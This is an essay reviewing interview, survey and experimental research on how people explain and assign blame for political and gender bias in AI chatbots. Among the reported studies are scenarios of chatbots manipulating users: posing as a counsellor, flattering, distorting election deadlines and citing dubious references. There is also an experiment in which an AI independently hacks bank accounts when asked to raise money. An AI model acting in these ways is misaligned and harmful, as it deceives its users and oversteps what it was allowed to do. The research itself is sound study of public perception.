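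CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* draws on interviews with people in the US and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. Interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. Some worried that chatbots were biased, while others considered them less biased than other sources. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so could not give biased information. Many Indian interviewees used chatbots to avoid bias in mainstream media. CNTI points out that developers train the underlying models largely on that same media, which these users had not recognized as a possible cause of bias.

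Those who did worry had different suspicions. At least one interviewee called chatbots a "black box" and feared that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. This explanation also assumes that the bias is deliberate, but the motive is commercial instead of political. An American wanted to know how much each source contributed to an answer, and suggested that a chatbot relying 70% on Fox News and 30% on CNN should try to keep it even. No other interviewee mentioned the weighting of sources, which has a large effect on answers about current politics. Several others could not offer an explanation. One asked, "Where does it get the information?" and then admitted to not knowing.

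Interviewees were much more patient with chatbots than with news organisations. When a chatbot got something wrong, they corrected it gently and carried on. Many checked an answer only if it felt wrong, often because it contradicted something they already believed. This habit could make their folk theories one-sided. If people look for a cause mainly when an answer annoys them, they will mostly explain bias against their own views, even if the chatbot favours those views just as often.

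### Who gets the blame

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked people directly who was responsible when a chatbot manipulated its user. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users under 30, most living in the US and nearly all the rest in China. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with two possible chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral. The researchers did not say in advance which was which.

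In the political scenario, a user asked whether Joe Biden could still be replaced on the ballot if he dropped out of the 2024 election. One of the answers distorted the deadlines. A participant thought this answer was meant to "make me feel bad about one political party". She added that if she were on the opposite side, she would "be happy and believe it and tell people". Her remark fits the prediction from Knobe's work that people judge a slant by whether it hurts their side, though she was predicting her own reaction.

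Participants blamed the company more for some kinds of manipulation than for others. When a chatbot pretended to be a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot supported its answer with doubtful academic references, only 11 named the company and 13 named the model. This may be because chatbots are known for inventing references, so people see a familiar malfunction, while a fake counsellor looks more like a product that somebody planned. Shi and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the political scenario.

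Participants' reasons included versions of all four explanations:

- **Deliberate design:** one participant blamed the company for "intentionally" making the model behave as it did.
- **Side effect:** some people read subtly biased wording as a generic safe response. Another participant thought a chatbot was agreeing with the user "so you stay engaged", which makes the flattery a by-product of the pursuit of profit.
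- **Training data:** a participant said that "the model itself might have bias", which the researchers took to mean flaws in the data or in the model's internal logic.
- **Error:** one person suspected a "technical issue".

People reacted differently to the two side-effect explanations. Those who attributed biased wording to caution tended not to notice any manipulation, while the one participant who thought the chatbot was trying to increase engagement was suspicious of it. A company that attributes bias to its safety training may therefore get more sympathy than one whose users suspect it of pursuing profit, even though neither intended the bias.

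Some participants did not name a single culprit. One held both the model and the company responsible but thought the company's disclaimer put it in "a grey area". Six blamed the user in a scenario where the chatbot flattered someone about their IQ, and one participant said users "just blindly trust" the system. Another said, "I don't know who to blame". These answers qualify the list above, because many people feel that something is wrong before they have an explanation for it, and some never form one.

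Training data was much more prominent in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025), which asked 25 people about gender stereotypes. The participants were nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men, recruited mainly through the researchers' American universities and social media. Everyone read stories that ChatGPT had written in early 2024 about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and a "person" doing ordinary things such as buying a car. In the researchers' larger sample of stories, the non-binary characters often struggled with their identity, while the men's difficulties were mostly about their careers.

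Participants disagreed about how objectionable ChatGPT's stories about non-binary people were. A non-binary participant was "definitely offended" by how one story reduced a person to a struggle, while two of the men saw nothing wrong with them. When the interviewer asked why ChatGPT wrote this way, participants pointed to the shortage of online material about non-binary people, biased portrayals in the media, and internet text that reflects society's prejudices. One said that models trained on biased real-life data "will reflect that". Another partly blamed vague questions for forcing the model to make assumptions.

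Participants who blamed the data still expected developers to fix the bias. Some wanted companies to train on more varied material, and one suggested "going out of the way to collect testimonies" from gender minorities. Others wanted the model to be penalized for bias during training, or wanted companies to be more open about its sources. It is coherent to believe that the bias came from society, that nobody at the company wanted it, and that the company should still fix it. A survey that made people choose between blaming the data and blaming the developer would miss this position.

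The two studies suggest that people blame data for stereotypes and companies for political or commercial manipulation. The type of bias might explain this difference, since a stereotype is easy to trace to society at large, while someone obviously benefits when a chatbot promotes a party or a product. But the researchers also asked different questions, which could affect the answers. Gaba and colleagues asked why ChatGPT had responded as it did, which invites people to name a cause. Shi and colleagues asked who was responsible and offered the model, the company and the user as examples, so participants had to think of training data themselves.

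### Whether the company comes to mind

Sundar and Nass argued that people respond to a computer without thinking of its makers, but drawings by chatbot users suggest that this depends on the brand. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, tried to book a hotel through both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, then drew the path they thought their information had taken.

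With Gemini, 12 of the 21 participants included Google. Four of those treated the chatbot and the company as the same thing. Another four saw Gemini as a go-between that passed information to Google, and they trusted it because they trusted Google. The last four gave Gemini a more active role and judged it separately from Google. With ChatGPT, all 21 drew a path from themselves to the chatbot and then to the booking service, and none included OpenAI.

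If people explain bias in the same way, a person who dislikes Google might immediately blame it for a slanted answer from Gemini but attribute a similar answer from ChatGPT to the chatbot itself. One participant reasoned like this about privacy, refusing to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record. But the hotel task may exaggerate the contrast, because Gemini used Google's own hotel service, so participants saw the company's name twice, while ChatGPT used Expedia. The interviews also took place around early 2024, when Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, and OpenAI has become much better known since. Leaving a company out of a drawing about a hotel booking is also weak evidence that someone would forget it during an argument about an election.

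People who leave the company out of their explanation may still hold the program responsible, as if it had a mind. In *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models*, Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain pictures made by Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Participants attributed various mental states to the program. Some developed a theory from the pictures, while others started with a theory and used it to interpret them. Starting with a theory is risky when judging bias, because someone who already believes that a system has an agenda can find support for that belief in almost any output.

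People who describe chatbots as having minds don't always mean it literally, though. CNTI's interviewees often said that chatbots "know" or "think" things, sometimes as shorthand and sometimes because they were confused. Shi and colleagues found the same mixture. Some of their participants believed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the model had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. "ChatGPT wants me to vote Democrat" could therefore be a claim about the machine, a criticism of OpenAI or a loose way of saying that the answer leaned left, and an interviewer can ask which the speaker means.

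### How far to trust these explanations

The main strength of the method is that researchers can ask such follow-up questions. Interviews can reveal explanations that researchers had not thought of, such as a friend supposedly hiding a Facebook post, and show how someone gets from an observation to a judgment about blame. They cannot establish how common an explanation is, which is why CNTI avoids quantitative terms for its findings. The 22 people who blamed the company for the fake counsellor were all young and had all used a chatbot at least five times in the previous month, so we cannot infer that about two thirds of the public would agree.

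Measuring how common folk theories are takes larger samples than interviews. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory*, collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. They used a second sample of 1,547 to find which metaphors went together and group them into fewer underlying theories, then repeated the analysis on another 1,597 people. Samples this large give a much better picture of what users in general believe, but researchers can't tell from a metaphor the reasoning behind it. Surveys about chatbot bias have mostly just measured how many people hold each belief.

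Interviews can also change what people think. Gaba and colleagues measured participants' trust in language models before and after each session, and it fell significantly. It fell most among people who began with a medium level of knowledge about bias. Perhaps an hour of thinking about stereotypes made participants more critical, or perhaps they gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study had no comparison group to separate these possibilities.

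Shi and colleagues' questions had an even more direct influence. The interviewer asked whether an answer felt "manipulative or deceptive", words that suggest an intention. If participants saw nothing wrong with either answer, the interviewer explained the type of manipulation the scenario was meant to illustrate. One participant said she "wouldn't have realized" otherwise. In ordinary use, she would not have noticed anything that needed explaining, so she would have had no reason to blame the company, the data or anyone else.

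## What surveys show about beliefs, trust and party

Polls can show how common each theory of chatbot bias is if pollsters ask about it. So far, they have often asked whether people trust AI, less often how people think it works, and almost never whether people think developers bias it on purpose.

### How people think the answers are made

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. About 30% used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The institute wrote mainly about attitudes to AI but published its full dataset, which *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used to study people's beliefs about the technology.

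When asked what a chatbot is for, 86% of people correctly chose "write and answer questions with text" over options such as controlling robots. Far fewer knew how it learned to write or what it does when someone asks a question.

| Belief | Share | Likely source of a slanted answer, if the belief were true |
|---|---|---|
| *How it learned to write* | | |
| It read huge amounts of text | 39% | The text |
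| Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% | The programmers, or a rule that had an effect they didn't expect |
| People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | The people typing |
| *What it does when asked* | | |
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Whoever filled the database |
| Guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | The patterns, or chance |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Whoever wrote the script |
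| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% | That person |

The last column is an inference. The pollsters did not ask about bias, so we don't know whether people who believe chatbots follow a script are quicker to blame the script's author.

People who think every chatbot answer was written in advance have very little room to explain a slanted answer as an accident. Someone must have written that answer and could have read it before users did, so the only innocent explanation is that the chatbot picked the wrong response. People who think the chatbot follows programmers' rules have other innocent explanations, because a rule meant to make it polite or safe could slant its answers as a side effect.

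The database belief could affect whether people notice a chatbot's bias and what they blame for it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library, as one of CNTI's interviewees did, may blame the material it contains. But the survey's wording was "the exact answer", which suggests that the chatbot has found a correct entry. Mishra worries that people who believe this will trust chatbots too much. They may not notice a slant at all. If they do, they might suspect that somebody tampered with the entry, since they would expect a record of facts to be neutral.

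Some of the answers that Mishra counts as wrong are partly right. Chatbots do look things up when they search the web. Developers write rules in the system prompt and pay people to write example answers for the later stages of training. None of the options mentioned feedback tuning, so even someone who gave both correct answers might not know that ratings can make a chatbot favor one side.

The error explanation depends on knowing that chatbots make things up. When the survey asked about AI "hallucinations", 51% chose the right meaning, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. People can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the jargon, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public does not know that AI invents things.

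Using chatbots doesn't seem to help people understand them much. Frequent users did better on how AI learns, but only 27% of regular users chose word prediction as the way it answers, compared with 28% of all respondents. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI. When the researchers then asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, roughly the 50% expected from guessing.

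That result is also a reason to be careful with the Searchlight figures. If everyone had guessed among the four options, each would have received about 25%, so some of the 28% who chose word prediction may have been guessing. Guessing can't explain why the database answer was so popular, but some people probably chose an answer on the spot and would choose a different one if asked again a week later. A belief held that weakly may have little influence on whom they blame.

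### Trusting it to be accurate but not impartial

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens around the start of April how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. About a third (32%) trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, 56% trusted it not much or not at all, and the rest were unsure. A larger share, 47%, trusted AI to provide accurate information, while 45% did not.

The difference means that at least 15% of people trusted AI to be accurate but did not say they trusted it to be unbiased. People who think a chatbot usually gets its facts right have less reason to explain a slanted answer as an error, and may look for a cause in the data or the company. However, when asked about "unbiased decisions", people could have thought of hiring or loans as easily as politics.

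The level of trust also depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, less than half of YouGov's figure for accuracy. Results also differ on whether AI serves the public interest. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 28.9% of Americans thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest, whereas 46% of the Rutgers sample were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Comparing groups who answered the same question is therefore safer than saying that a fixed share of the public trusts AI.

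Several of YouGov's other questions relate more closely to motive. More people were very concerned about AI spreading political propaganda (56%) than about AI reinforcing societal biases (37%). Propaganda implies a purpose, but YouGov didn't specify whose, so this result doesn't show a widespread belief that developers bias chatbots deliberately. A campaign that uses a chatbot to write thousands of fake comments is spreading propaganda even if the chatbot's developer is neutral.

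YouGov also asked who should be legally responsible when someone uses AI to create defamatory content. The company alone was chosen by 18%, and both the company and the user by 49%, so about two thirds wanted the company to bear at least part of the responsibility, even though the user in the question had prompted the system to produce the content. Someone who asks a neutral question about a Senate race hasn't asked for a slanted answer, so people might put more of the responsibility for one on the company.

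The evidence on suspicions about money is less clear. In January, YouGov asked 8,306 adults what they thought AI tools more often prioritise when recommending products (*When current AI tools recommend products*, 2026). The most popular answer got only 35%, and the most popular answer about future tools got 37%. Americans don't agree on what drives these recommendations, and the fear of hidden commercial interests that some people expressed in CNTI's interviews may or may not be common.

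### Why Republicans might like the companies and dislike the answers

Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to trust AI to be unbiased. In YouGov's April survey, 35% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans trusted it at least a fair amount, a gap that sampling error could easily explain with a few hundred people in each group. Independents were lower, at 28%.

Democrats and Republicans do differ in how much they trust companies with AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. In that survey, 65% of Democrats were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 53% of Republicans. Two years earlier there had been no meaningful difference between the parties.

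The party gap reversed in the Rutgers surveys. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence had barely changed. Rutgers used an online panel that does not select people at random, but the party gap moved in the same direction in Pew's surveys, which do represent the adult population.

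Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their opinions of some companies. In an annual ranking of corporate reputations by Axios and The Harris Poll, Republicans scored OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gaps for Meta, Nvidia and X also widened. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a gap of one point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

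Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. It seems odd, then, that Republicans think better of the companies than Democrats do.

Part of the answer may be that most people have never given the slant much thought. In April 2024 a team at Elon University asked 1,020 adults whether AI systems' answers about politics were mostly fair to each party or mostly biased against it, and 63% were unsure about Republicans and 64% about Democrats (Rainie and Husser, 2024, *AI & Politics '24*). Among Republicans, 36% saw a bias against Republicans, compared with 15% of Democrats. The nearly two thirds of Republicans who did not say so could account for much of the party's goodwill towards AI companies, and the Republicans who admire OpenAI may largely be different people from those who resent ChatGPT's politics.

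Chatbot use has grown a lot since then, but Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults still do not use chatbots and only 13% get news from them. Many Republicans have only heard about slanted answers, or have not heard of them at all. The study that Free Systems describes showed people answers and asked them to look for slant. A person may notice slant when asked and still judge OpenAI by its products, its share of the economy or what it might do to jobs.

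The change of president is probably more important, because the gap opened as the new president took office and views of the government's role in AI shifted in a similar way. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the Democratic share rose by 20 points to 74%. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of the industry may reassure Republicans.

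Anthropic's case is a rough test of this idea. The company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans' warmth towards AI companies follows the administration's, they should feel little towards Anthropic, and the one-point gap is consistent with that. But Anthropic is only one company, and it differs from OpenAI in many other ways.

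Grok was the only chatbot Brookings tested that had shifted noticeably, so it is hard to argue that Republicans warmed to the industry because its products had moved closer to their views.

Republicans might also see the lean but not blame the developer for it. Someone who thinks ChatGPT picked up its politics from left-leaning journalists can dislike its answers and still admire OpenAI. Folk theories would then be central to the puzzle, but nobody has tested this. Pollsters would have to ask the same people whether a chatbot leans, why it leans and what they think of the company. If this explanation is right, Republicans who see a left lean and blame the data should rate the company higher than those who think the lean was deliberate.

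Young conservatives seem relaxed about AI's politics. In a Rasmussen survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, commissioned by the Heartland Institute, half of the conservatives supported letting AI determine people's rights, including rights related to speech and religious practice, compared with 34% of moderates and 25% of liberals (Washington Times, 2025). People probably wouldn't give those decisions to a system they thought favored the other side. But the survey's question about policymaking describes "an advanced AI system" (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*), so respondents may have pictured something quite unlike today's ChatGPT.

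Even so, more than half of Republicans lack confidence in AI companies, and 57% in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation, close to the 62% of Democrats who did. Such suspicion can affect a single conversation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are less open to persuasion by a chatbot they believe is biased against their party.

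### The question that pollsters have not asked

No pollster in any country appears to have asked directly whether developers intend their chatbots' political lean. The Elon poll comes closest, but a respondent who said the answers were biased against Republicans could have had any of the four explanations in mind.

A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws, did include a statement about motive. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is "operating to install a rich and powerful elite". The quotation also calls AI hostile to the working man and a threat to American ideals, so people may have been agreeing with any part of it. Hawley attributes the plan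 to AI itself and does not mention developers. Suspecting a plan to empower the rich is also different from suspecting that OpenAI wants Democrats to win.

We have to go back to social media for a survey question that covers both a company's act and its intention. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how likely it is that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" likely answers, and counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

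| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72% | 85% | 62% |
| 2020 | 73% | 90% | 59% |
| 2022 | 77% | not available here | not available here |
| 2024 | 83% | 93% | 74% |

The belief that social media platforms deliberately censor political views was already common in 2018 and grew in both parties. In 2024, 66% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats thought such censorship very likely, a much wider gap than the party difference in overall belief. The 2018 figures come from Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018), the 2020 party figures from Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020), and the later figures from Pew Research Center.

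The series shows that most people will attribute intent to a technology company when a pollster suggests it. They do not need to feel like victims to do so. In 2018, 62% of Democrats thought that platforms censored on purpose, but only 16% thought that major technology companies favoured conservative views over liberal ones. So at least 46% of Democrats thought the censorship was intentional but did not think the companies favoured conservatives. Some may have approved of the censorship, if they were thinking of posts that they, like the companies, found objectionable. This counts somewhat against the prediction, drawn from Knobe's chairman case, that people see intent mainly in outcomes they dislike.

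An equivalent figure for chatbots would probably be lower, because a chatbot can favor one side without anyone having decided that it should. Platforms remove posts deliberately, usually under a written rule, and have done so publicly, as when they banned Trump in early 2021. The closest parallel is a chatbot that refuses to discuss one side's topics, which looks much more like censorship than a slightly warmer description of one candidate does.

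Pew's wording may also raise the numbers. The question includes a motive, that the sites find the viewpoints objectionable, and people with only a vague suspicion can easily answer "somewhat likely." A poll that offered bad data, side effects and malfunction as alternative explanations would give people other ways to express distrust.

The party pattern may not carry over at all. In 2018, 64% of Republicans thought that major technology companies favoured liberals, which made deliberate censorship easy to believe. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios in 2026 that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right" in its reputation data. If Republicans no longer consider these companies opponents, they may see a left lean in ChatGPT but doubt that anyone intended it. Democrats, who now trust the companies less, may be quicker to suspect that a lean is deliberate,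 even when it favours their side.

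## Experiments on blame and motive when an algorithm is biased

Psychologists have studied what motives people see behind software that discriminates against women, though pollsters have not asked the similar question of whether developers bias their chatbots on purpose. In the psychologists' experiments, all participants read about the same biased outcome, and only the person or machine behind it varies. Any difference in the motives participants attribute must therefore come from what they believe about people and machines.

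### A biased recruiter and a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, most of them about a fictional technology company called AeonTech. Many women apply to AeonTech for engineering jobs, but it hires almost none of them. An audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where each applicant receives one to five stars. Some participants read that a human resources specialist systematically gave women fewer stars, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did. The story was based on a program that Amazon built and later scrapped, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

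In the first study, 230 people rated how far they agreed that the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women, and did not want to hire women for high-skilled jobs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the specialist averaged 72 for this prejudiced motive and the algorithm 54. The researchers report such gaps as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

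The gap in motive was d = 0.69, where by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People also thought the algorithm much more objective than the specialist (d = 1.04), although both had treated women the same way.

Even so, 54 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants were willing to call an algorithm sexist, though they may have meant different things by it. Calling a program "sexist" can mean only that it treats women unfairly, whereas saying that it "dislikes women" attributes an attitude to it, and the average combines the two.

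The second study measured moral outrage, meaning how angry, outraged and disgusted people felt about the discrimination. Among 770 people, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm (d = 0.42). Bigman and colleagues argue that the algorithm caused less outrage because people saw less of a prejudiced motive in it, and their results are consistent with this. People rated the algorithm about 15 points lower on prejudiced motive, and each point of motive was associated with 0.85 points of outrage. Multiplying these gives an expected drop in outrage of about 13 points, close to the actual 12. After the researchers accounted for motive, outrage did not differ significantly between the specialist and the algorithm.

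They also asked whether the specialist or algorithm had intended not to hire women. Intention explained some of the difference in outrage too, but motive explained about two and a half times as much. People seem to care more about why someone discriminated than whether they meant to. However, this kind of analysis cannot show whether people judged the motive before they felt outraged. Someone already furious with the specialist might call the specialist sexist for that reason, much as people in Knobe's side-effect experiment may have seen intent because they wanted to blame the chairman.

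The basic finding has held up, although the size of the effect varies a lot. The second study began with 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage (p = 0.098), so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies all found less outrage at the algorithm. The effect was largest (d = 0.80) in the smallest of these studies, which had 122 people, and weakest (d = 0.26) in a study of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. The estimate from the British sample is probably the best guide to how the general public would feel.

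Using an algorithm does not necessarily protect a company. In another study, 458 people rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning about the discrimination. At first, they were more outraged if the company used an algorithm (24 against 11), apparently because many people think a machine should not screen applicants at all. Afterward, the scores were 65 and 60, not a significant difference. Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but it started higher, so the company ended up no better off.

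When 211 people judged two companies side by side, they rated the one using an algorithm slightly less negatively for treating women badly than the one using a human recruiter (54 against 60). They also gave it less credit for treating women well (42 against 51). If people judge chatbots similarly, a company that works hard to make its product politically fair can expect little credit for it.

Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain why people go easier on algorithms. Overall, 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms were modestly less outraged by the program than by the person (d = 0.34), and the difference was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. Those who rated their knowledge well below average were equally outraged by both. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, as the Rutgers survey showed, but people who know about training data may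 be more willing to blame the data.

### What people infer from the makers

Bigman and colleagues tested whether people judge a biased algorithm differently when its programmers might be prejudiced against women. They asked 783 people in the United States and Canada to imagine that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. Some read only that an algorithm was responsible, while others also read about the company that had developed it. In one version, men had founded and managed the company, 95% of its programmers were men, it paid men more, and it was known in the industry as a hostile place for women to work. In another, women ran the company, and it employed and paid men and women equally. Both scales in the table run from 1 to 7.

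| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motive | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the company known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the company that treats women well | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The program lost its advantage over the human recruiter when people learned that a sexist company had made it. They thought it was as prejudiced as the recruiter and were just as outraged. The difference in outrage between the two software companies was large (d = 0.79), even though their programs had treated women the same way.

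The good reputation lowered outrage by 0.56 points compared with hearing nothing about the makers, while the bad reputation raised it by 0.31. The bad reputation may have had a smaller effect partly because outrage was already close to the top of the scale. The drop in outrage under the good reputation runs against an idea Bigman and colleagues had considered, that people are angriest when a company with good values misbehaves.

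Participants were not told that the programmers had put their views into the software. Some presumably assumed it, which would be the deliberate-design explanation. Others may have thought that careless men had missed the problem, or may have disliked anything the company made. Bigman and colleagues compare this last reaction to people refusing to wear a shirt that Hitler had worn. The ratings do not distinguish these reactions, and the story changed the company's leadership, staff, pay and reputation together.

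People may be easy to sway here because they have no settled view of how an algorithm becomes biased. In a small additional study, 183 people read about a program that discriminated against women and considered whether it had been trained to copy earlier decisions, follow its programmers' beliefs, or decide independently. They agreed with all three explanations about equally. Someone who finds the training-data and deliberate-design explanations equally plausible could well choose between them based on a single fact about the developers.

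For a chatbot, that fact might be a news story about an AI executive's political donations. A Republican who had thought ChatGPT's lean was an accident of the data could then decide that its makers wanted it, without learning anything new about how they built it. This is an extrapolation from hiring, and discrimination against women is far less disputed than a political lean. Experiments with messages about a chatbot's party lean test the idea more directly.

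People disadvantaged by a bias may also react to it differently. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human recruiter. Women showed the same tendency, but it was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. If the difference is real, partisans disadvantaged by a chatbot's political bias may be less willing than others to excuse it because it came from a machine.

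Bigman and colleagues also tested whether people reacted differently when the algorithm seemed more human. Among 737 people, those who read that it formed tastes and opinions "just like a human" thought it more prejudiced than those who read that it was a mathematical tool (60 against 46, d = 0.43), but both groups were equally outraged. The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of machines that seem human, and that this offset the effect of seeing more prejudice. If so, perceiving more motive does not always make people angrier. The finding also matters for chatbots, which are far more humanlike than software that sorts CVs.

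### A contradictory result

A conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, reported the opposite finding, although Bigman worked on both projects. Across four studies, the 1,252 participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way.

The work has apparently never appeared as a full paper. The poster's abstract acknowledges the conflict with earlier research but does not explain it, and it includes no effect sizes or scenario details. The earlier studies suggest some possible explanations. Participants would have seen more motive in the algorithm if the stories mentioned its programmers or gave it humanlike preferences. They may also have resented the use of software in hiring from the start, as they did at AeonTech. Or the human in the story may have seemed unusually innocent,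 for instance because she was a woman.

None of these is a full answer, because even the program from the sexist company only matched the human recruiter's score in the published studies. This is a guess, but people might rate an algorithm higher if they understood "sexist" as describing its results, since a program applies the same bias to every applicant, more consistently than a person would.

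I would give the published studies much more weight, because their materials and data are public and the main result has appeared in several samples. But the poster is a reason not to assume that people are always less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person. A company that blames its algorithm to calm critics could find that they think worse of the algorithm than they would of an employee.

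### Blame without a motive

In the last of Bigman and colleagues' studies, 225 men imagined that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. They considered the company less liable if an algorithm had rated the women than if a person had (49 versus 67 out of 100, d = 0.61). The motive they attributed to the algorithm or the person accounted for about three quarters of that difference.

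Participants read that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of discriminatory intent, which makes the result less surprising. They were deciding whether the company was prejudiced and had no chance to call it negligent. When experimenters ask about blame more broadly, people often blame companies that meant no harm.

Malle, who worked with Knobe on what people count as intentional, later developed a path model of blame with colleagues that allows for this. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the model in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, people first consider whether someone caused the harm and did so intentionally. If it was unintentional, they consider whether that person had an obligation to prevent it and could have done so. A developer with no political aim can still have failed to prevent a harm that they were obliged and able to prevent.

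*Blaming Humans and Machines* examined how people divide blame between an AI system, its developer and its user, meaning the firm or hospital using the system. In the first of three studies, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a job applicant rejected by an AI system. In different versions of the story, the system gave no reason, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 6.

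The sexist reason increased blame for the developer most. It accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much people blamed the developer, 8% for the hiring firm, and about 1% for the AI system, which was not statistically significant. Although people heard the bias from the AI system, they mostly blamed the developer and the firm for it. This counts against the idea that users forget about a system's makers, but the questions named the developer, so participants didn't have to think of it themselves.

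Two larger studies, with 406 and 538 people, used a hospital scenario in which an AI system wrongly decided that a patient could wait. The patient recovered in some versions and died in others. The death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital, while a discriminatory reason for the decision had its largest effect on blame for the developer. The researchers suggest that people blame the developer for how the system decides and the hospital for the results of relying on those decisions, because that is what each can control. OpenAI both builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it could attract both kinds of blame.

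Across the three studies, people blamed the developer about as much when the system gave a non-discriminatory reason for its decision as when it gave no reason. This gives companies some reason to doubt that openness will reduce suspicion. But the explanation was a single sentence about one decision, which is quite different from a company publishing its training methods.

Participants were also hard to persuade that a developer lacked control. In the third study, some participants read that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous they thought the system was and had no significant effect on blame. Someone who hears that a chatbot "learned" its politics from text may likewise still think the company was in control.

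People who blame the AI may also blame its developer. The researchers sorted 993 participants' written reasons for how much they blamed the AI. Those who stressed the AI's role blamed it 1.8 points more than others did, and they also blamed the developer slightly more. Someone who says "ChatGPT is biased" may therefore be willing to blame OpenAI as well.

### A developer that knew and one that never checked

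Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a more dramatic failure, in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In some versions Brown tells it to break into the bank, while in others he only asks it to "generate money quickly" and the AI comes up with the hacking.

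People's judgments depended heavily on whose idea the hacking was. In an experiment with about 160 people, Brown's blame averaged 87 out of 100 when he ordered the hacking and 50 when he did not. The AI's averaged 47 when he ordered it and 74 when he did not. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, his blame reached 94. People evidently blame an AI less than a human for the same choice, which fits the hiring studies, but they still blame the AI a lot.

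The fourth of the five experiments added the developer to the story. In one story, safety tests had shown that the system could find ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the system properly. The table gives average ratings out of 100 from 159 people.

| | Developer | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| *User ordered the hacking, and the developer had seen the risk in tests* | | | |
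| Caused the harm | 78 | 54 | 86 |
| To blame | 78 | 49 | 88 |
| Could foresee it | 81 | 53 | 71 |
| *User only asked for money, and the developer had not tested properly* | | | |
| Caused the harm | 82 | 73 | 38 |
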